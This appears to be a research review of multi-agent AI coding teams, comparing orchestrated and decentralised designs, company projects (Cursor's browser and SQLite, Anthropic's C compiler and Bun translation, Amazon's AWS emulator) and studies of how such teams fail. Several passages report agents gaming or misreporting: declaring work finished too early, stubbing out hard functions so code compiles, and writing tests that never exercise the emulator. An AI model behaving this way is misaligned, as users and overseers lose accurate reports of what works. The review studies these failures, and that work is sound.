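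Other model families used workers less consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 started many workers, but its teams scored no higher than a single agent and cost about twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated unless the instructions encouraged it. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost.

### How many workers are useful

In the earlier experiments, the orchestrator chose the size of its team. Samway and colleagues next gave a Sol orchestrator exactly 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. Adding planners kept raising the score, by a total of 2.2 points between 2 and 16 planners. Adding implementers or verifiers raised the score only up to four workers. Between 4 and 16 workers, the score fell by 1.5 points with implementers and 1.1 with verifiers, but both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

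The recorded runs suggest why. Each planner ran the reference program about seven times regardless of the number of planners, so two planners ran it 15 times in total and sixteen ran it 109 times. With sixteen, the orchestrator received over four times as much text about the program. Adding implementers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. The average work order shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400, and Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%. Yet the orchestrator ran the reference program only five or six times after the last report, whether it had two modules to combine or sixteen. When there were more verifiers, each had a narrower job and did less checking.

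Two implementers almost never wrote to the same file, so conflicting edits were not the problem. However, the experiment does not show that four implementers is a general limit. All the workers ran on the cheap model, so adding implementers also moved more of the programming to a weaker model. With stronger implementers, or an orchestrator that tested larger teams more thoroughly, the result might have kept improving. The experiment also ran each team size only once.

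Samway and colleagues report that sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. These figures match a comparison with the all-Sol team that delegated every stage, which cost $2.55 per task. The all-Sol team that delegated only planning scored slightly higher and cost $1.24 per task. Compared with that team, the Luna planners seem to have saved nearly 40% and lost about 1.8 points. This is still a useful saving, but much of the 70% comes from not delegating implementation and verification.

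Letting workers send messages while they worked did not help either. All-Sol teams scored about the same as before, while all-Luna teams with detailed instructions scored 7.1 points lower. In Sol teams with detailed instructions, about 84% of messages went from workers to the orchestrator, which would receive their reports anyway. About half of the messages Luna workers tried to send failed, usually because they used the tool incorrectly or addressed an agent that did not exist.

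### Ten ways to organise four agents

Teams of the same size can differ in who owns which code and who can reject it. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising a team, usually of four agents. Each team built ten web applications taken from a university course, such as a messaging service and an online shop. After each of up to three rounds, an automated grader tested the running application against a list of requirements and returned its findings to the team. On student projects, the grader's scores agreed closely with those of teaching assistants.

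The table gives each mode's best score out of 100, averaged over the ten projects and three models (GLM-5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4).

| Mode | How the agents work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | A tester writes acceptance tests before the others write code | 83.3 |
| Rotation | Agents exchange roles after each round | 83.3 |
| Feature owners | Each agent builds one feature from screen to database | 82.5 |
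| Pipeline | An architect, two programmers and a tester work in turn | 81.9 |
| Manager | A manager who writes no code plans, assigns and approves | 81.6 |
| Competition | Two teams build everything and the better version wins | 81.5 |
| Shared list | Agents claim tasks from a common list | 79.3 |
| Attacker | One agent tries to break what the others build | 77.1 |
| Layers | Two agents build the screens and two build the server | 76.9 |
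| Open-source review | A change needs a reviewer's approval | 73.5 |

The manager mode, which is the closest to an orchestrated team, scored slightly above the overall average of 80.1 and was the best mode on two of the ten projects. These averages do not support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that heavy oversight by a manager makes results worse. However, the manager mode could be expensive, costing $72 per project with GLM-5.2, compared with $57 for the pipeline.

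The best division of work depended on the program. Splitting the work into layers gave the highest score, 96.3, on a system for managing permissions, where the screens and the server needed only a clean interface between them. The same split scored 57.2 on a system for tracking a company's equipment because it divided closely coupled code. A single operation in that system had to change stored data, enforce access rules and update a log, and no agent was responsible for the whole operation.

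Scores within one project could differ widely. On the messaging service, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 90 with the pipeline and 43 with open-source review. Most other combinations of project, model and mode ran only once, so some of the large differences may be luck. The experiment can help a developer choose between teams, but without a single-agent baseline it can't show that any of them is worth paying for. The pipeline's agents worked almost entirely one after another, so its good result raises the question of whether a single agent could have done as well.

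### Teams without an orchestrator

If the orchestrator limits the useful size of a team, one remedy is to remove it. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same instructions apart from its name. Each agent reads a shared board of findings, announces the part it wants to build and writes that part in a separate copy of the project. It then compares its work with the reference program, merges it into the main copy and chooses its next task. If two agents claim the same part, they settle it by direct message. The board also records failed ideas so other agents do not repeat them.

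The team had six hours to rebuild each of the five hardest ProgramBench programs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The single agent had the same time and was prompted to continue whenever it stopped.

| Agents | Average of five programs | pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

These figures are the shares of hidden tests passed. Larger teams also reached a given share sooner. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, while eight agents took an hour and a half.

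The gains are real progress on very difficult programs, but they come from comparing teams over equal time, and Zhan and colleagues report no costs. Because the harness started agents gradually, the 1,024 agents ran for about 4,800 hours in total, roughly 800 times as long as the single agent. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents added 4.1 percentage points. A user with a deadline and almost unlimited money might find that worthwhile, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a large team to do better at equal cost.

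The experiment also did not include an orchestrated team of the same size, so it can't show that removing the orchestrator caused the improvement. The agents took over some of the orchestrator's work. In the team of 128, they chose reviewers with relevant experience and handed merging over to other agents. In the team of 1,024, several agents specialised in integration and, unlike a single orchestrator, could replace one another when one was busy or failed.

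Such a team needs coordination as well as a shared folder. *AgentRoom* (2026) compared arrangements that used equal amounts of computation and found that agents working at the same time without coordinating did worse than a single agent. Merging their edits automatically kept the files consistent, but the agents could still pursue incompatible plans. The improvement came mainly from having agents claim files, announce progress and check what the others were doing. A language model assigned most of the quality scores, so the evidence is weaker than hidden tests would provide.

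*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents that each knew only their own requirement. With open models and access to the tests, agents working in parallel succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 96% for a single agent. Letting one agent finish before the next began recovered much of the loss and used a similar number of tokens. Giving each agent a second turn used more tokens and did not raise the success rate.

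In other settings, too, Yuan and colleagues found that neither more agents nor deeper recursion consistently improved outcomes (*Rethinking Multi-Agent Collaboration: When More Is Less*, 2026, cited by Lyu and colleagues).

### Do teams help more on easy or hard programs?

Samway and colleagues found that a team's advantage generally shrank as programs became harder. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used it very differently:

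| | Samway and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Their own | Codex |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Extra high |
| Instructions to the team | Minimal, or a detailed plan in three stages | One sentence allowing delegation |
| Workers | Usually up to 5 | Up to 20 at once |
| Task sample | All 200 | 30, with 10 at each level of difficulty |
| Runs per task | 3 | 2 |
| One agent's average score | 52 to 58 | 76 |
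| One agent's cost and time | $0.24 to $0.38, 2 to 3 minutes | $5.69, 39 minutes |

The last two rows suggest an explanation. An agent that stops after two or three minutes has probably missed features even in a small program, and a few investigators can find them quickly. The same short effort makes little difference to a huge program. An agent that works for 39 minutes has probably finished most of what it can do on the small programs, so a team has more room to help on the large ones. Agensh is consistent with this, since eight agents barely improved the average on the five hardest programs, but 128 agents working for hours did improve it.

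The instructions may also have contributed. Samway and colleagues' detailed version told the single agent to check its work thoroughly, and Lyu and colleagues found that such advice could recover much of a team's gain on hard programs. A better-instructed baseline would make teams look less useful on hard programs. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage on easy programs also appeared when they were minimal. The stage of delegation also matters. When Samway and colleagues' orchestrators delegated only implementation, the pattern reversed and the teams generally did worst on easy programs.

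The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median gain in Lyu and colleagues' random sample was almost the same on hard programs (2.0 points) as on the others (1.7). Their evidence on hard programs comes more from two newer models and from six extra hard tasks outside that sample. Samway and colleagues had far more tasks, but ProgramBench rates only 18 programs as hard, so their estimate for that group is probably much less certain than the one for easy programs. Running the same tasks in both harnesses, at both levels of reasoning effort, would show whether the length of the single agent's work explains the rest of the disagreement.

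## Large projects built by agent teams: what companies report

Most controlled experiments have given a team a few hours at most, but some companies have let teams run for days or weeks, on software with up to a million lines of code. Their reports are good evidence of what a team can build, but weaker evidence that a team was the best way to build it, because they rarely include a comparison with a single agent on the same task. Each company also sells models or coding tools like those it used.

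### Cursor's browser

Cursor sells software for programming with AI. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the company developed a harness for large teams of agents by having them build a web browser from scratch.

The project began with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Lin repeatedly told it to keep going, but it lost track of its plan and often reported success far too early. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the harness could produce a simple browser that did not run JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Lin expected a single agent to take far too long to build a complete browser, so Cursor switched to teams of agents.

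Cursor's first team had no orchestrator. Agents of equal rank recorded their work in a shared file, and each had to lock the file before changing it so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held locks for too long, failed to release them or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's change if the file had been altered since the agent had last read it. The system broke down less often, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

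The second design gave the agents fixed roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to start another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. The plan also couldn't change until the round ended, so some agents spent a long time going in the wrong direction.

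Cursor next removed the judge and merged the planner into the executor, which could now change its plan and start workers at any time. The executor had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the project was finished. It began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the browser complete too early. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many jobs at once.

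In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide its own part in the same way. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one handoff report, including any concerns and unexpected findings, to the planner that assigned the work. Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everything. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became the kind of bottleneck that the queue calculation predicts for a single orchestrator, and Cursor removed it.

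This team ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the browser has over a million lines of code.

Cursor reached this speed partly by letting some errors through and relying on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. When it had required the code to be entirely correct before every commit, one small mistake could halt the team, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figure, and suggests having an agent prepare a clean copy before any release.

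Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project's automatic checks on GitHub were failing and it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor added instructions within days. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as described in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison was impressed but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox soon. Lin also admits that the agents used some existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves, until Cursor banned specific libraries in a later run.

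Cursor changed the models and the instructions as well as the harness, so the sequence of designs is not a controlled comparison. The structure of the code also affected how fast the agents worked. In the later run, after they divided the browser into many self-contained packages, they spent much less time waiting for code to compile (turn into a runnable program) and worked several times as fast.

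### An old and a new harness on SQLite

Cursor's next project, in July 2026, is closer to an experiment. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the old harness with an improved one on the same task, with the same models and the same amount of time. Each team of agents had to rebuild the database SQLite in the programming language Rust, working from SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents about these tests.

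Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the teams with the new harness had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and those with the old one between 11% and 77%. All four new teams later reached 100%. The contrast was greatest when every agent ran on Grok 4.5:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the comparison | just under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
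| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54 | 9 |

The old team made 68,000 commits in that time, about 70 times the new team's rate, so the new team made only about 1,000 in its first two hours. If the new team kept up that rate, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, while the old team had about one per commit. Most of the drop in conflicts therefore seems to come from the new team making far fewer commits.

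The new harness also produced much smaller programs. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as the worker model, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new team's had 9,908. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner, the old team's engine had 19,013 lines and passed 97% of the tests, while the new team's had 4,645 lines and passed all of them. Some of the extra code was probably duplication, since the old Grok team had built three separate SQL packages, but a smaller program is not always easier to maintain. The tests check only query results, so a perfect score doesn't show that the database is fast or that it would survive a power failure.

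This is good evidence that the harness matters, although Cursor reports only one result for each combination. The new harness may also suit some models better than others. Cursor planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol but used GPT-5.5 instead because agents running Sol went into runaway loops.

### Remedies for duplication and conflicts

Cursor changed many things between the two harnesses, so the experiment can't show which changes helped. They do address specific problems Lin saw in earlier runs.

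Cursor's planners sometimes built the same concept in different ways because they did not know about each other. Cursor then instructed planners to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the team have to decide the same question. Planners that knew about each other could still undo each other's changes to the same file. They now record decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to it. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

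Cursor now uses a neutral agent to resolve each merge conflict. In the first report on the browser, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Unlike the old integrator, the neutral agent steps in only when two changes conflict, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

Some files grew too large because many agents each added a little code and nobody was responsible for the file's overall size. When a worker reports such a file, the harness now blocks further commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

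Agents were also reluctant to change the core of a program, even when it was wrong. Cursor now allows an agent to make a small change outside its own part if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version stops compiling, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt. A worker with this permission might have repaired the rebuild of Lua, in which the core gave the libraries no access to the call stack. But the method works only when the compiler can detect the change. The compiler would not have caught the bill splitter's new rule about refunds, because the rule changed no types or function names.

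Cursor also wrote its own version control system because git slows down when hundreds of agents use it at once. Lin reports a peak of 1,000 commits per second. The successful Grok run averaged about eight commits a minute in its first two hours, so the system's speed is unlikely to explain that run's result.

### Reviewers with different evidence

Cursor experimented with what its reviewing agents could see. Some received the full record of a worker's conversation, some only the worker's output, and some only the program as a whole. It also tried reviewers that ran on different models.

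Each kind of evidence makes some errors easier to find. The full record can show that a worker skipped a test or misread its work order, but the worker's reasoning may also persuade the reviewer that a mistake is correct. A reviewer that sees only the new code judges it without that reasoning. A reviewer that reads the whole program is more likely to notice that the new code repeats a function from another file.

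Lin found that no kind of reviewer caught everything and that reviewers with different blind spots worked well together. This fits the theoretical prediction that a second reviewer helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Lin suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite programs, but gives no error counts for any combination of reviewers.

### Anthropic's C compiler

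A large team can also manage without an orchestrator if the tests are good enough. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C at Anthropic in early 2026. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can compile Linux for three types of processor.

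Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. Locks had failed at Cursor, where every agent needed access to the same file, but here each task had its own lock. The agents also used a newer model, and the many separate failing tests gave them obvious independent tasks.

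Carlini worked mainly on the tests and the conditions the agents ran in. This included finding good test suites, adding tests for mistakes the agents were making, and blocking commits that broke existing features. Carlini also kept test output to a few lines so that it didn't fill the agents' context windows.

The arrangement stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was effectively one huge test, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

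The finished compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on the x86 processors used in most PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations off. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

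Carlini compared models rather than ways of organising agents. The earlier Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Carlini does not report what a single Opus 4.6 agent would have achieved with the same $20,000.

### The translation of Bun

Bun, which Anthropic acquired in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator had agents translate 535,496 lines of its code from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 agents worked at once, using an early version of Claude Fable 5. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000.

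The agents followed loops that Sumner had designed with Claude's help. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. After the first translation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents as tasks.

Sumner did a substantial part of the work. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the loops and changed the instructions when something went wrong instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when agents got packages to compile by replacing difficult functions with stubs, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

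The original Zig code and Bun's existing test suite defined the correct behaviour. The tests were in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They made over a million checks on each platform. Sumner merged the Rust version only after all of them passed, with no tests skipped or deleted.

The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One change passed a block of memory to a library that would use it a moment later, after Rust had freed it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer spotted the fault. This shows how such a reviewer can help, but Sumner didn't compare these reviewers with ones that saw the reasoning.

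The tests and reviewers still missed 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents translated a debugging check that also called a necessary function. Zig always runs the function call inside such a check, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the call was missing there even though the test version worked.

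Bun's new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one, and Anthropic now uses it in Claude Code. Willison (2026) examined an installed copy of Claude Code and found a version number that supports this. Sumner's informed estimate is that three engineers would have needed about a year for the translation, but this doesn't show how long one agent would have taken. The project was unusually easy to divide because every file already had a working original.

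### The AWS emulator

In November 2026 Amazon released a program that imitates more than 200 services of AWS, its cloud computing business, on a developer's computer. People and coding agents can use it to test software without an AWS account. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, took the idea of building it with agents from Anthropic's compiler, which suggested that agents can build a program on their own if they have a precise specification and a working example. Amazon had its public descriptions of each service's operations as the specification and AWS itself as the example.

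The agents first write a test and correct it until the real AWS passes. They then develop the emulator until it passes the same test. Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, gives an example from a service that passes messages between programs. Once one program has received a message, the service must hide it from the others until a time limit runs out.

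Goldberg's first prompt produced a rough version of that service in 15 minutes, and agents built rough versions of the rest over a weekend. Turning these into a reliable product took much longer. Thousands of agents contributed, and Willison (2026) counts 29,684 commits in the project's first three weeks. Goldberg's team built the safeguards that kept the agents' work within limits but neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so the product's quality depends heavily on the tests.

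Checking the tests against the real service first is essential. Robotocore, a separate AWS emulator that agents also built, had 7,083 tests written overnight. A review found that 96% of them never contacted the emulator. They only triggered an error in the software that sends requests, so they would have passed with the emulator switched off. The project deleted 6,811 tests and added an automatic check for the problem.

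Amazon publishes scores for how closely its emulator matches AWS. These scores can't show whether using thousands of agents was better value than using a few. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026), Amazon also documents limits in how the emulator handles access permissions, regions and stored data.

The compiler, Bun and emulator projects all had working programs that could supply correct answers. The SQLite teams had only a manual, though an unusually thorough one, so their success is stronger evidence that agents can work from a written specification alone.

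### Do cheap workers lower quality?

Cursor's SQLite project also led the company to recommend cheap workers. A strong model makes the plan and the important design decisions, Lin argues, and cheaper models can then follow its instructions. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each run:

| Models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planners, Composer 2.5 workers | $1,339 |
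| Grok 4.5 only | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 planners, Composer 2.5 workers | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 only | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 only | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 only | $20,057 |

Cursor graded the two runs that used only Opus 4.8 or only Fable 5 informally, so its claim of similar quality is based on the other four runs. Those two runs probably aren't a single-agent baseline either. Lin says the models ran "on their own", but also describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output, which suggests a team of agents all using the same model.

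Cursor has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells Composer 2.5. Cursor's maker also now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model".

Samway and colleagues varied one feature of a team at a time and found the opposite. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol implementers with the much cheaper Luna, the team's score fell by three points, to slightly below that of a single Sol agent.

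The tests may explain part of the disagreement. All four of Cursor's graded teams eventually reached 100%, so the final scores can't show any difference in quality. After four hours, their scores spanned 12 points, enough to hide a three-point loss. Samway and colleagues averaged results over 200 programs, few of which were close to a perfect score, so they could detect a much smaller difference.

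The strength of the workers probably matters more. Composer 2.5 is cheap, but The Decoder reports that it performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks. Luna is clearly weaker than Sol, as Samway and colleagues found when their teams with a Luna orchestrator scored low. Cursor's result may therefore show only that a good model can be cheap.

More detailed plans could also help cheap workers. Cursor's planners are supposed to settle every design question before they delegate, whereas Samway and colleagues' workers saw only short work orders. Cursor's two teams with Composer workers offer a small test of this explanation. The Fable 5 planner used far fewer tokens than the Opus 4.8 planner, but its workers used several times as many. Judging by the bills, the workers cost more than $1,300 under Fable, compared with $411 under Opus. Shorter plans may have left the workers with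 more to figure out, but Fable may also have planned a larger program, since its team wrote about twice as much code.

Cursor's teams also had more time. Samway and colleagues' teams with cheap implementers stopped after minutes, so an implementer's mistake was likely to remain in the finished program. In a run of several hours, other agents can find and repair such mistakes, so weak implementers might slow a project without lowering its final quality.

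The difference in review is the least certain explanation. Cursor used several kinds of reviewer, while Samway and colleagues' orchestrators did little checking after the last worker reported. Better checking should catch more of a weak worker's mistakes, but Samway and colleagues' teams with Luna workers at every stage, including verification, still scored about five points below all-Sol teams. Extra reviewers may need to be stronger than the workers they check.

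Cheaper worker models can also save money by using fewer tokens. Workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus planners and Composer workers, a 23-fold difference that The Decoder attributes almost entirely to price. But the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, while the other used only 2.6 billion. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the GPT-5.5 workers must have used at least 3.9 times as many as the Composer workers. Price per token can therefore explain at most a sixfold difference in cost.

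In the fairest comparison in Cursor's data, the planner stayed the same and replacing Opus 4.8 workers with Composer 2.5 reduced the cost from $5,153 to $1,339. Cursor has published the code from the more expensive run, so anyone could grade it with the same tests, although hourly scores would be more useful for judging the workers than another final result near 100%.

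## How orchestrated teams fail: studies of recorded runs

Companies mostly describe the failures they managed to fix, so their reports can't show which kinds are common. Researchers have tried to find out by reading the logs of many runs, which record all the agents' messages, tool calls and results, and classifying what went wrong. Scores alone can't provide this information, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this makes benchmarks that report only passes and fails less credible.

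### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of these failures. It covers 1,642 logs from seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, and HyperAgent repairs existing code. AG2 mostly solved mathematics problems, AppWorld's agents operate everyday apps, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude from the same period, all now outdated.

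Six annotators read 150 of the logs without a fixed list of categories, noted each problem and grouped similar ones together. To check that the resulting definitions were clear, three annotators labelled the same logs separately and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is how often the annotators agree and q is how often they would agree by chance. For example, if they agree on 94% of labels and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77, so the shares below depend mainly on a model's judgement, which was good but not perfect.

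| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Departing from the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
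| | Not asking about something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

The bill splitter could have a system-design failure if the ledger's work order did not define when the job was finished. After its tests passed, the worker might keep rewriting the same function and rerunning the tests until it reached its step limit.

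Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, give an example of misalignment from one of the recorded runs. A programmer agent setting up a daily job put a time in hours and minutes into a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester did not know the programmer had misunderstood the format, and tested the schedule without checking the field first.

Cemri and colleagues give an example of a verification failure in a chess program written by ChatDev. The reviewing agents checked that the code ran, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

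### What the labels leave open

The label "misalignment between agents" also covers failures that need only one agent, including the most common failure in the group, acting against one's own reasoning. Ishfaq and Melo reread 242 logs with this label and found only 39 that clearly showed one agent acting without taking account of what another knew, intended or was supposed to do. They had set aside another 258 from AG2, in which an assistant solved mathematics problems with a partner that only executed its code and so had no beliefs or intentions to misread. They probably also rejected some real misunderstandings, because they wanted to turn each log into a test question with a clear answer and so applied a strict standard.

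A single agent can also repeat steps, ignore a requirement or stop too early, as Lyu and colleagues' single agents did on ProgramBench. Cemri and colleagues did not label a matching set of single-agent runs, so all the shares in the list describe what goes wrong in teams, but not how much of it results from using a team.

### Attempted repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems, ChatDev and AG2, with either clearer prompts or a new workflow. In ChatDev, the clearer prompts gave senior roles the final say. The new workflow sent code back for review until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every comment had been addressed, or until a limit was reached. In AG2, the clearer prompt included an instruction to check the answer separately, and the new workflow used a solver, a programmer and a verifier. The results are below.

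| System and task | Original | Clearer prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

ChatDev's gain on small programs is the largest, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 programs, of which the original version solved 8 and the best repaired version solved 13. Even the best version failed on more than half of them. The new workflow also allowed more rounds of review, and a single agent given the same extra model calls might have improved too.

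### Mistakes that the team does not correct

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) gives a taxonomy of communication failures among agents that debate an answer over several rounds. This setup differs from an orchestrator directing workers. Most of the tasks were questions about medicine, finance and general knowledge, with some short programming problems. The models were open, with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

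Pitre and colleagues used language models to build the taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. To test it, three people each described the errors in 200 of the debates before seeing the categories, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. The researchers also had a model label 500 successful debates, using instructions that did not reveal the outcome. The table shows how many debates contained each type of problem.

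| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreement, such as settling too early | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in successful and failed debates, but they corrected more of them in the successful ones. This finding is useful but partly true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer must have left some mistake uncorrected. The comparison left out the programming tasks.

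The researchers' comparisons of team designs are more informative. On questions that required several documents, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. For a coding team, the closest equivalent to the search tool is a test or a reference program, which lets agents check their work instead of relying only on one another's opinions.

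### Planting faults on purpose

Logs show which faults occurred, but not easily whether a given fault made the run fail. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 15 kinds of fault in working teams. Their main measure is the share of previously solved tasks that a team still solves with the fault present. MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 normally solved 146 of HumanEval's 164 problems. When the researchers altered its plans to make them impossible to carry out, it solved 64 of those 146, a score of 43.8%.

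The table shows MetaGPT's results with two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.

| Planted fault | Tasks still solved |
|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | over 93% |
| Missing information | over 90% |
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44% to 56% |
| Invented facts | 23% to 45% |
| Two roles merged into one | 24% to 32% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | at most 14% |
| An order to trust other agents without checking | as low as 0% |

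Ordinary program code handled the message faults, for example by discarding duplicates, so recovery did not depend on a model detecting them. MetaGPT's agents could usually find missing information in their shared pool of documents.

Faults in the instructions did far more damage. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user wants a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the fault adds that no discount may exceed $5. Ten per cent of such an order is always more than $10, so the two rules conflict. An alert agent asks which one to change, while another just writes code that caps every discount at $5. The graders probably used the tests for the original task, in which case an agent that followed the altered instructions would have failed. The score of 0% under blind trust is surprising, since much of what the agents were told to trust should have been correct. The prompt that told them to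 trust it may have disrupted more than their checking.

A stronger model did not always recover better from faults. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 22 points when the fault was an invented fact. But in Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, GPT-5 succeeded on only 6.3% of its tasks after a faulty instruction to trust other agents, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 70.6%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 following the instruction more strictly.

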